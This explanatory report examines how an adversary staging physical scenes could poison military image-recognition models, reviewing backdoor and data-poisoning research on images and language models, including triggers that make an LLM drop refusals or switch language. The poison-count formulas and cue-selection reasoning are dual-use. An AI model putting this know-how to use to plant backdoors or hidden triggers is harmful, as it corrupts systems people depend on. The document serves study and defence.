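# How much of an enemy's reconnaissance data an adversary must control to poison models trained on it

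## How a model can be poisoned through what its sensors are shown

Armed forces use image-recognition models to find vehicles, weapons and people in satellite and drone pictures. These models learn from examples, and the most useful examples are pictures of an opponent's equipment in the places where the opponent keeps it. An opponent who knows this can try to arrange what the pictures show so that the model learns something false. Whether that could work depends on how many false examples it takes to make a model misbehave, and how many the opponent could plausibly get into the training data without direct access to it.

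### Military use of recognition models

The best-known system is Maven, a platform that the US government owns and Palantir develops. It combines drone video, satellite imagery, maps and intelligence reports. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, cites defence officials according to whom US forces relied on Maven to find and strike over 2,000 separate Iranian targets during the first four days of Operation Epic Fury. Image recognition is only one part of Maven, so that figure shows reliance on the whole platform, not just its image models.

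*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, gives a clearer account of where those models got their examples. Contractors trained them on large amounts of imagery and video from drones and other air and space sensors. The models that US forces took to Somalia in December 2017 had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia. Shabibi also reports that during a 2019 raid in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it that killed two men. A survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected the claim of civilian harm.

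Ukraine has done the most to turn footage of an enemy into training data. Its Avengers Labs platform holds about 5 million battlefield images and video frames, which show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, among other things (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems built on this data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time. Russia has announced its own combat-data platform, which more than 40 organisations have joined, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026, *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI*). Poland's military has bought software that automatically analyses radar satellite images (Adamowski, 2026, *Germany, Poland tap SATIM to analyze military satellite imagery*).

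Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, report that China and Israel are also adopting AI decision-support systems. They warn that analysis on this scale makes corrupting the data a possible military strategy in its own right.

### How a recognition model learns

A recognition model is usually a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights. In supervised learning, developers give it images together with the right answers, called labels. The model produces an answer for an image, a formula called the loss scores how far that answer is from the label, and the training algorithm nudges the weights so that the loss falls. Over the N images in the training set, the algorithm is looking for weights θ that make the average loss small:

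L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output and ℓ is the loss. The training set consists of the images selected, and usually labelled, to train the model. It is normally a small part of what a military collects.

This formula does not distinguish features that make a vehicle a tank from features that merely appear alongside tanks in the pictures. If every tank in the training set stood on snow, using snow as a cue would also lower the loss, and the model could learn to rely on it. Developers often run into this problem by accident, and poisoning causes it deliberately.

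The evidence involves two kinds of model, classifiers and object detectors. A classifier gives one answer per image, such as "tank". An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and assigns the box a class, so a single picture of a depot may produce forty answers. In *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) point out that this gives an attacker more ways to do damage: a wrong class, a misplaced box, too many detections or none at all. They doubt that poisoning results for classifiers carry over directly to detectors. Detectors also learn from missing labels, because ordinary detector training treats an object that the labeller leaves without a box as background, and the model learns to ignore things that look like it.

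### What poisoning is and what it can aim at

Data poisoning means causing a model to learn something false by influencing the data it learns from. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it more narrowly, as an adversary controlling a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. A staged scene fits this definition indirectly, because the victim inserts the samples. The Israeli think tank INSS (2026) attributes the method's power to its acting "upstream", since the people who rely on the finished system may never see the original manipulation.

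An attacker may try to make the model worse at everything, which NIST calls availability poisoning. This tends to be difficult, because an attacker who does it by supplying wrong labels may need to corrupt a large percentage of the samples. It is also fairly easy to detect, because the standard accuracy figures drop.

A narrower aim is to make the model err on one kind of target, for example by missing a type of launcher wherever it appears. NIST describes attacks on such a subpopulation that need only a small number of poisoned samples, proportional to its size. Hiding a rare vehicle would therefore take fewer poisoned samples than hiding a common one. But militaries test their models before they use them, and Liezenga and colleagues expect that extensive testing would expose a detector that always fails on one class.

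A backdoor avoids this problem. It is a learned fault that appears only when a particular cue is present. The cue, often called a "trigger" in the literature, is an object, marking or arrangement that the model has learned to associate with a wrong answer. Ordinary test images do not contain the cue, so test scores stay high. A backdoor can also require few poisoned images, because the model has to learn only one extra association and clean images, which lack the cue, don't contradict it. Researchers measure a backdoor's effectiveness by its attack success rate, which is the share of test images containing the cue that the poisoned model gets wrong in the intended way.

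NIST notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the model's later inputs, since the cue that triggers the backdoor has to be in both. This is hard for a criminal attacking a company's software but easier for an army under observation, which owns the vehicles in both the peacetime and wartime pictures.

Poisoning differs from evasion, the term researchers use for attacks on a finished model. Poisoning changes the model itself before anyone relies on it, and the fault remains until someone finds it or later training removes it. Defense One (2025) describes a Chinese supplier that advertises inflatable, full-scale decoys of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Used in the ordinary way, such a decoy misleads a person or a model only while it is in view, and it leaves the model unchanged.

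The same inflatable decoy could deceive a trained model or poison a new one, depending on whether its picture ends up in a training set, and armies may not keep the two purposes apart. Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that the Chinese military teaches its troops both to alter how vehicles appear to sensors and to feed junk or poisoned data into an opponent's systems.

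### An adversary who can only arrange the scene

Most poisoning experiments assume favourable conditions for the attacker. In the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017, the attacker pasted a small patch into some training images and changed their labels to a class of his choice. Poisoning with wrong labels is called dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the labels match what a labeller sees. NIST calls clean-label poisoning more realistic but says it typically requires more poisoned samples.

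The adversary considered here can only build staged scenes, which are real arrangements on the ground, such as decoys or marked vehicles, set up for an opponent's sensors to photograph. It cannot edit files or set labels. This is a tighter restriction than "clean-label" usually implies. Many clean-label attacks depend on subtle, calculated pixel changes to training images, and an adversary who painted those changes onto a vehicle could not expect them to survive weather, distance and a changing camera angle. Liezenga and colleagues rule out injected noise in a military setting because strict security protects both the data and the imaging equipment. They consider a physical patch on a tank or a building more plausible.

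Even their scenario is easier to carry out than a staged scene. They assume that the poisoned images arrive through large open-source datasets that nobody inspects in full, so only the later use of the patch happens in the field. With a staged scene, the poisoning has to happen there too. There is some evidence that everyday objects can act as cues. NIST cites work by Wenger and colleagues, who poisoned facial-recognition systems with sunglasses and earrings. But sunglasses fill a good part of a portrait, while a marking on a vehicle may cover only a few pixels of a satellite image.

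Suppose a country puts a certain marking on its decoy vehicles in peacetime but not on its real ones. A rival photographs both for years, and its analysts recognise the decoys and either label them "decoy" or draw no box around them. A model trained on these photographs learns to associate the marking with objects it should ignore, even though every label is correct. When war comes, the country puts the marking on its real vehicles, and the model fails to flag them.

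The only false thing in this scenario is the correlation between the marking and decoys, which the adversary can end whenever it chooses, whereas the shape of a gun barrel is harder to change. The attack also requires the rival's analysts to recognize the decoys and the model to then draw the wrong conclusion from the marking. If the decoys deceive the analysts, they will label the marked vehicles as tanks and the model will learn to associate the marking with tanks, which doesn't help the adversary.

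Between the scene and the finished model lie seven steps:

1. The adversary stages the scene.
2. A sensor images it. For a satellite this takes an overpass, a period in which the satellite is positioned to image the place, and usually also tasking, the decision to point the sensor there at that time.
3. The collecting service keeps the image.
4. Someone selects it for the training set, by criteria that the adversary does not see.
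5. A labeller, or software under a labeller's supervision, labels it.
6. The developers check the data, and may remove the image or correct the label.
7. The model learns from it, and the false association is still there when training ends.

An image that drops out at any step contributes nothing to the poisoning. The adversary directly controls only the first step and usually gets no sign of how far an image went.

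This is one reason why NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world. The cases it documents are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from new material after their release, and the attackers relied on that. Avengers Labs has the same property, since Antoniuk reports that it is continually supplemented with new combat data. Such updating gives an attacker repeated chances. But anybody could talk to Tay or email a Gmail address, whereas a military chooses where to point its cameras and which pictures to use, so these cases are weak evidence of how likely each chance is to succeed.

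### Counting the poison

Researchers report results either as a poison count, the number of poisoned examples in the training set, or as a poisoning rate, which is that number as a share of some larger set. A rate means very little unless that set is specified. In the marked-decoy example, with invented figures, the rival has collected 5 million images and selected 100,000 of them for training. Of these, 2,000 show decoys, and 200 of those show a decoy with the marking.

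| The 200 poisoned images as a share of | Size of the whole | Share |
|---|---|---|
| everything collected | 5,000,000 | 0.004% |
| the full training set | 100,000 | 0.2% |
| training images of decoys | 2,000 | 10% |
| training images that contain the marking | 200 | 100% |

All four percentages describe the same attack. Quoted alone, the first makes the attack seem trivial, while the third makes it seem hopeless because a tenth sounds like more than an adversary could control.

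The last row is the cue share, which is the percentage of training examples containing the cue that carry the false association. It behaves differently from the other rows. If 50 pictures of real vehicles with the same marking entered the training set, the cue share would fall from 100% to 80%, while the share of the full training set would stay at almost exactly 0.2%. Those 50 pictures could matter a lot, because they are the only ones that contradict the false association.

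The share of the data an adversary controls also depends on the unit used to count it. A detector's training set can be counted in images or in boxes, and one image of a staged vehicle park contains many boxes. Video complicates the count further. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's announcement *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data* mentions millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, which works out at dozens or hundreds of frames per flight. One drone pass over one decoy might therefore count as a hundred poisoned examples, or as a single example repeated a hundred times with small variations.

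Headline numbers usually don't account for this. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a large language model, but that figure counts text files and does not translate into a number of vehicles, overpasses or frames.

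## Whether the number of poisoned examples matters, or their share

In the marked-decoy example, 200 poisoned images made up 0.2% of the training set. If the rival adds clean images until the set is ten times larger, and the adversary stages nothing more, the poison count stays at 200 but the poisoning rate falls to 0.02%. Whether this weakens the attack depends mainly on its aim. For a backdoor, experiments suggest that the count matters far more than the rate, provided that the cue hardly ever appears in clean images. An adversary who wants to make the model worse at everything needs a certain rate, so each clean image the rival adds reduces the damage.

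### Poison counts in language models

The best evidence on the number of poisoned examples comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 poisoned models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). At each size they used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. For the two smallest sizes they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times.

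Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured how much the phrase raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how hard text is to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

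The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The attack was about as strong on the larger model, even though the poisoned share of its training text was more than twenty times smaller.

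Souly and colleagues then tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training at poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the rate. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same training batch. Training algorithms adjust the weights once per batch, and the researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the association.

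The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack success rate. In a language-switching test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

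In the formulas Souly and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows extremely slowly, roughly as log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. In their formula for Llama, making the dataset a hundred times larger adds only three or four poisoned examples. They warn that other formulas would fit the same points.

The number of poisoned examples required does not depend on the amount of clean data, but it depends heavily on other factors. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, to a sixteenth of its value raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. An adversary would not know the learning rate.

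Backdoors also faded when training continued on clean data alone. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model they faded slowly, and three backdoors that started out almost equally effective faded at different speeds. Clean fine-tuning weakened backdoors more, and after 100,000 clean examples the one in Llama had almost disappeared. Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster still. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. A military that keeps updating an existing model with new pictures might therefore weaken an old backdoor without knowing it was there, unless the new pictures contain fresh poison. One that retrains from scratch on its whole archive would teach the model the association again each time.

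There are good reasons not to apply the figure of 250 to reconnaissance images. The experiments used text and fairly simple backdoors, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more data. The attacker also wrote every poisoned example in full, including the trigger and the response, whereas an adversary who stages scenes controls neither the final pixels nor the label. A marking on a vehicle also looks different as the angle and light change, while a phrase is identical each time it appears. The finding that clean data did little to dilute the poison may still apply to images, because the reason for it doesn't depend on text.

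### Why a count can be enough

A simplified model shows why clean images that lack the cue need not weaken a backdoor, however many of them there are. Let t be 1 if an image contains the cue and 0 if it does not, and suppose the model's output is

f(x) = g(x) + b·t

where g(x) depends on everything else in the image and b is a weight for the cue alone, starting at zero. The false association is learned when b becomes large. At each training step the algorithm averages the adjustments that the B images in a batch call for. An image without the cue has t = 0, so it calls for no change in b at all. Only the K poisoned images push on b, each by an average amount r. In one pass through N images the algorithm takes N/B steps, and with learning rate η the total change is roughly

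change in b ≈ η·K·r / B

The result does not depend on N, the size of the training set. A larger training set makes poisoned images rarer in each batch, but it also means more batches, and the two effects cancel.

Real networks do not keep a separate weight for each cue, so g(x) and b affect each other. The cancellation also assumes that a larger dataset gets proportionally more training, as it did in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If a developer fixes the number of training steps instead, the model trains on each poisoned image less often as the dataset grows, and the change in b becomes proportional to K/N. The rate then matters again, even though no clean image contradicts the cue.

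Studies often find that a backdoor takes a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, however large the dataset is, but some backdoors have needed a minimum share. Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to poison the human preference ratings that companies use to tune chatbots. When they poisoned less than about 5% of the ratings, their attack failed to produce a backdoor that worked on all requests.

### When clean images contain the cue

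The calculation changes if the cue also appears in images with the right answer. Let C be the number of clean training images that contain the cue. The cue share is then

cue share = K / (K + C)

Every row below has 250 poisoned images in a training set of 100,000, an overall poisoning rate of 0.25%, but the cue share ranges from 100% to a small fraction.

| Poisoned images with the cue (K) | Clean images with the cue (C) | Share of the full training set | Cue share |
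|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0 | 0.25% | 100% |
| 250 | 25 | 0.25% | 91% |
| 250 | 250 | 0.25% | 50% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 0.25% | 9% |

If a model can tell these images apart only by the cue, it minimizes the usual classifier loss by giving the false answer a probability equal to the cue share. At a cue share of 91%, it will almost always give the false answer when the cue is present. At 9% it will give the right answer, and the 250 poisoned images will have had very little effect. If there are only two possible answers, the switch comes at 50%, where C equals K.

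This also shows when the rate becomes important again. If a cue occurs naturally in a fixed fraction p of clean images, then C grows with the training set. To keep the cue share at s, the adversary needs

K = p·N·s / (1 − s)

where N is now the number of clean images. Take a cue that appears in one clean image in a thousand, such as a common type of tarpaulin. For a cue share of 90%, the adversary needs 900 poisoned images if the rival has 100,000 clean ones, and 9,000 if the rival has a million. The required count grows in step with the dataset, exactly as it would if only the rate mattered. With a marking that nobody else uses, p is close to zero and the requirement stays flat.

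An adversary therefore has a strong reason to choose an unusual cue and to keep it off its real equipment until it wants the backdoor to work. It cannot fully control either how unusual the cue is or where it appears, because a crew may copy the marking or an ally may use something similar. The model works from pixels, so C should also include anything that looks like the cue at the image's resolution, such as stains, shadows and cargo. A marking that is easy to recognise from ten metres away may have thousands of lookalikes in satellite images.

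The rate at which contrary examples would weaken a real backdoor is less certain than the formula suggests. Souly and colleagues did not vary C, and their triggers, such as a run of three Latin-sounding words, hardly ever occur in ordinary text. They tested their models on similar phrases, which mostly failed to set off the backdoor, so a model can learn a cue quite precisely, at least in text. A large network may also find some other difference between the poisoned images and the clean images that contain the cue, and learn to give the false answer only when both the cue and that difference are present.

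### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean images without the cue can make a backdoor stronger.

One of their experiments trained a small image classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The poison was 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labelled as 7. The training data also included 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, all unpatched and correctly labelled. When the researchers added the patch to test images of these four digits, the classifier labelled only 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised the figure to 60.5%, while the classifier still labelled at most 0.3% of unpatched test digits as 7. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure from 9.8% to 6.2%, so the increase did not come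 from having more data as such.

This is probably because the poisoned images alone fit two explanations, either that the patch means 7 or that the digits 0 to 4 mean 7. Clean images of those digits rule out the second. The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the clean data, so the clean data's effect was on how far the backdoor spread to other classes.

The effect was larger in language models. In one test, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers. A copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German had written these lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and the fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 similar lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. With 100,000 clean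 lists, the effect still required about 500 poisoned ones to appear.

They summarise the mechanism in a simple regression model, where L is the fraction of the unwanted trait that the trained model shows when the cue is present:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the poisoned behavior to the task and to the cue, respectively. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), L is about 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% once 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. With only 250 poisoned examples, L could not exceed 14% however much clean data the developer added, so the formula still requires a minimum number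 of poisoned examples. At extremely low poisoning rates, the real models departed from the formula, and the backdoor weakened again once the average batch held less than one poisoned example.

In the marked-decoy example, the contrasting clean data would be pictures of real vehicles without the marking. They teach the model that vehicle-shaped objects normally get a box, so it may learn to associate the marking with the ones that don't. A rival's archive is full of such pictures, so the adversary doesn't have to supply any.

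Pictures of unmarked decoys would have the opposite effect. The model could learn from them to recognise a decoy by whatever gives it away to the analysts, such as a missing shadow or a wrinkled surface, and the marking would then add no information. Clarke and colleagues describe the same difficulty in earlier clean-label attacks, where the labels are correct and a model can learn them from an image's natural features and ignore the cue. For a staged scene this may be a bigger obstacle than dilution. The decoys need flaws that the analysts can recognise but that are harder for the model to use than the marking. Even a cue share of 100% does not help if the model can recognise the decoys without the cue.

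### Tests of constant counts on images

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) is the most direct test for images of whether an attack needs a constant number of poisoned examples. Carlini and Terzis attacked models built like OpenAI's CLIP, which learn from pictures and their captions instead of from labels. They pasted a checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the image area onto some training pictures and gave those pictures captions that described the wrong thing.

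With 300 poisoned pictures, the backdoor was about equally strong in training sets of 50,000 and of 3 million. With 75, it held up in sets of up to a million pictures but was weaker at two and three million. A fixed number of poisoned pictures therefore worked about equally well across a sixtyfold range of dataset sizes, but only above a minimum, and the results for 75 pictures suggest that this minimum rises slowly in very large sets. The researchers based this comparison on how similar the model's internal representations of patched pictures were, because measuring the backdoor's success directly would have required training far more models. When they did measure it directly, 300 poisoned pictures in 3 million gave a success rate of about 50%.

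Several details of this experiment matter if the trigger is a marking on a vehicle, which could appear anywhere in a picture. When the researchers placed the patch at random positions, 75 poisoned pictures produced almost no backdoor, although the same number worked when the patch was always in one corner. With more than about 300 poisoned pictures, random placement worked better. A patch of 2 × 2 pixels failed, while one of 4 × 4 pixels worked. Models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, whereas those with 30 million learned it every time.

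Carlini and Terzis also caused a model to misclassify one particular picture, chosen in advance, with only three poisoned examples out of 3 million. This worked 40% of the time. The result is of little use for a staged scene, because it applies to a single picture that the attacker already has, and no future reconnaissance photograph will match that picture pixel for pixel.

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a benchmark for comparing attacks on image classifiers, reports a messier result. The researchers held the poisoning rate at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images, 5 of them poisoned, to 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned.

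| Attack | Aim | Success with 5 poisoned images in 500 | Success with 500 poisoned images in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | one chosen image | 46% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | one chosen image | 100% | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | any image with the cue | 6% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | any image with the cue | 26% | 53% |

When the number of poisoned examples rose a hundredfold and their share stayed the same, the two backdoors and feature collision grew stronger, but the convex polytope attack became much weaker, for reasons the researchers do not establish. In this comparison, success did not depend only on the share, which would have left the two figures in each row equal, or only on the count, which should have made every attack stronger. When the researchers repeated the comparison under a single common training procedure, most success rates were low and no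 clear trend appeared.

All four attacks rely on calculated pixel changes that nobody could stage on the ground, so the percentages are of limited use here. Their fragility is still relevant, because it shows that a poison count means little without a description of the training it was measured on. The clean-label backdoor succeeded 86% of the time with 500 poisoned images in its original setting, but only 1% of the time with the same number after Schwarzschild and colleagues added standard steps, such as randomly flipping and cropping the training images.

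A recent theory tries to explain why large datasets offer so little protection. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how strong a cue has to be for a given attack success rate. Strength here means how far the cue moves an image from where it would otherwise lie, so a strong cue is generally a more visible one. If α is the strength and π is the poisoned share of one class, then

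- α is proportional to π^(−1/2) for a model that works with fixed features
- α is proportional to π^(−1/4) for a model that learns its own features, as modern networks do

When the poisoned share falls to a hundredth of its previous value, the cue has to be ten times stronger in a model with fixed features but only about three times stronger in a model that learns its features. A model that learns its features can develop what amounts to a detector for the cue, with a response that grows much faster than the cue does.

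Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism for the near-constant counts in language models, but it explains only part of them, because success in their theory still falls with the share when cue strength is fixed. This may be because clean images in their model already vary along the same direction as the cue, so many contain a weak version of it, much like a cue share below 100%. They confirmed the two exponents on simulated data fitted to three small image collections, with between 1% and 36% of a class poisoned, far above 0.00016%. The trade-off they describe is still plausible for staged scenes. An adversary that can place fewer examples can compensate with a bolder marking, but this makes the marking easier for an analyst to notice.

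### Damage to the model as a whole

An adversary who wants to make a model generally unreliable cannot ignore the clean data, because every clean example helps the model do the ordinary task that the adversary is trying to disrupt.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this in language models. For each poisoning rate ε they trained a poisoned model and a matching clean one, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative damage Δ followed a power law:

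Δ ≈ A·ε^a

where A and the exponent a depended on the size of the model and how long it had trained.

In a well-behaved case, a would be 2. Clean training brings the weights to a point where the loss is as low as it can get, and at the bottom of a smooth valley the ground is flat. A small share of poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to ε, and because the ground is flat there, the damage rises only with the square of that distance:

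Δ ≈ ½·ε²·(vᵀGv)

Here v is the direction in which the poison pushes the weights, and G describes how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the number of poisoned examples is fixed, ten times as much clean data therefore reduces the damage to about a hundredth. Halder and colleagues prove this assuming that the loss is smooth and has a single well-defined minimum, and that the kind of poison stays the same as its share of the data changes.

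In their real models, however, the measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues propose that this is because rare examples carry a lot of the information in the data and training stops before the model has learned all of it. In a simplified model that they can solve exactly, the exponent depends on how much clean data there is for each feature. For one setting of that model, cutting the poisoning rate to a hundredth cuts the damage to about a hundredth when clean data is plentiful, but only to a tenth when it is sparse. In the sparse case, a feature may have only a few clean examples, and a single poisoned one can outweigh them. They have not verified the assumptions needed to apply this simplified model to real language models.

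Nobody seems to have measured the exponent for reconnaissance imagery. If the sparse case applies anywhere, it would apply to rare equipment that the rival has photographed only a few times. For common vehicles, general sabotage looks like a poor choice for an adversary who can stage a few hundred scenes, which fits NIST's observation that such attacks may need a large percentage of the data.

### Limits that apply to any learner

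The experiments above tested particular models and training procedures. Two theoretical results concern how much poison would defeat even the best possible learner, and both express that amount as a share of the training data.

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved the older one in 1988. Suppose an adversary controls a share β of the training examples and can fill them with anything, including wrong labels. If β reaches

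β = e / (1 + e)

then no learning method can guarantee an error rate below e. For an error rate of 5%, the adversary needs about 4.8% of the data.

Suppose a kind of image makes up a share e of the clean data, and every poisoned example is an image of that kind with the wrong label. Clean images of this kind then make up (1 − β)·e of the training set, and poisoned ones make up β. These shares are equal when β = e/(1 + e). The training set then contains as many wrong labels as right ones for this kind of image, with nothing to show which are genuine, so the learner could be wrong about the whole kind whichever label it assigns.

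This holds for every learner that has only the training data to go on, even one with unlimited computing power. An analyst who knows what a launcher looks like can break the tie. The bound also describes a worst case, in which the adversary knows the task perfectly and chooses both the images and their labels. An actual neural network may fail when a much smaller share of its data is poisoned, so a defender can't assume that any amount below the bound is safe.

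The same argument applies to backdoors if the kind of image is "images that contain the cue". The tie then comes when K equals C, which is a cue share of 50%. If no clean image contains the cue, e is zero, and so is the share of the data that the adversary needs. The bound offers no protection against a backdoor with a unique cue, because mistakes on images that never occur in clean data do not count towards the error rate.

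The more recent result is still partly a conjecture. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that the tolerable amount of poison depends on how hard the task is. If the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a particular input right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. The intuition is that a learner has to draw on at least n examples, and once the set contains about N/n poisoned ones, a random draw of n will include one on average.

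In a training set of 100,000 examples, the lethal dose would be about 1,000 poisoned examples for an object that the best learner could master from 100 examples, and about 10 for an object that took 10,000. The conjecture leaves out a constant factor, so these figures are orders of magnitude at best. But they suggest that models are easier to poison on objects that are hard to recognise, such as camouflaged or partly hidden vehicles.

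Wang and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the distribution of the clean data and can both insert and remove examples, whereas someone staging scenes can only insert them. They also assume that the learner takes its labels entirely from the data, so swapping two labels throughout the training set would swap its answers. They prove the relationship for a few simplified problems, including one where the learner can only memorise and one where each class forms a round cloud of points.

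The conjecture concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates how much an attack can reduce overall accuracy, because the poisoned examples that change a model's prediction on one test image may not affect its prediction on another, and a single set may be unable to change them all.

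A lethal dose of N/n grows with the training set, whereas Souly and colleagues found constant counts. These results are compatible because the conjecture concerns the most poison the best defence could tolerate, while the experiments tested ordinary training. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues suggesting that learners can in principle withstand an attack if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set. An attack that uses 250 documents however large the training set becomes meets that condition, so some training method should be able to resist it, although standard language-model training did not.

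## Amounts measured for image classifiers and object detectors

In experiments on photographs of vehicles, faces and everyday objects, researchers poisoned from about 1% to more than half of the training set, in most cases between about 75 and a few thousand images. In nearly all of the experiments the attacker also set the labels, which an adversary who stages scenes cannot do. The one test below that used ordinary photographs with correct labels usually failed to produce a backdoor, but it used only a few dozen poisoned images.

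### A test on military vehicles

In the experiment closest to the military case, Liezenga and colleagues at TNO fine-tuned two pretrained object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on 1,456 images they had gathered from public sources. The images contained 2,438 objects, labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks.

The TNO researchers used a version of BadDet, a set of attacks on object detectors that Chan and colleagues published in 2022. They blended a small patterned square into the top-left corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". If the backdoor worked, the detector would label other vehicles as military trucks whenever the square appeared. They tried nine sizes of square, from 10 to 50 pixels wide, and the ranges below cover all nine. The F1 score combines missed objects and false detections into one figure, and 100% is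 perfect.

| Detector | Poisoned share of training images | Attack success rate | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 95% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The attack passed 50% in only one of the 45 combinations of detector, poisoning rate and patch size. That combination required poisoning 40% of the training images, and the detector's F1 score on clean images fell from 94% to 72%, a drop that ordinary testing would reveal.

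Even these success rates probably overstate what the patch did. The poisoned detectors often mistook vehicles for military trucks about as frequently in clean images as in images with the patch. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the wrong labels caused the errors and the patch contributed little. A detector that ignores the patch is trained on many tanks labelled "tank" and many similar ones labelled "truck", so its predictions become less certain for tanks in general, which is closer to general sabotage than to a backdoor.

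Patch size had no clear relationship with success. An attacker would have to find a good combination by trial and error, and Liezenga and colleagues doubt that a real adversary could do this unnoticed. They question whether the attack is practical, but add that even a 17% success rate could cause problems in an operation.

If 1,000 to 1,200 of the images were used for training, a poisoning rate of 20% meant 200 to 240 poisoned images and 40% meant 400 to 480. Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor that worked about half the time by poisoning 300 images out of 3 million, so a small number of poisoned images does not alone explain TNO's poor results. The method does not explain them either, because the original BadDet attack also put its patch in the corner and reached 76% on one standard image collection and 49% on another, with 30% of the images poisoned.

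The dataset may be part of the reason. It is small, has few classes and consists mostly of pictures taken from the ground, in which the vehicles look fairly large. The researchers also added every patch digitally. They say that firm conclusions about military detectors require larger and more representative datasets.

### Real objects as cues

In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) had much more success with real objects. They photographed 10 volunteers with and without seven cues: coloured stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. For a given cue, they labelled some of the photographs showing it as one chosen person and added them to the clean photographs. They then retrained the last two layers of a face-recognition model on the mixture.

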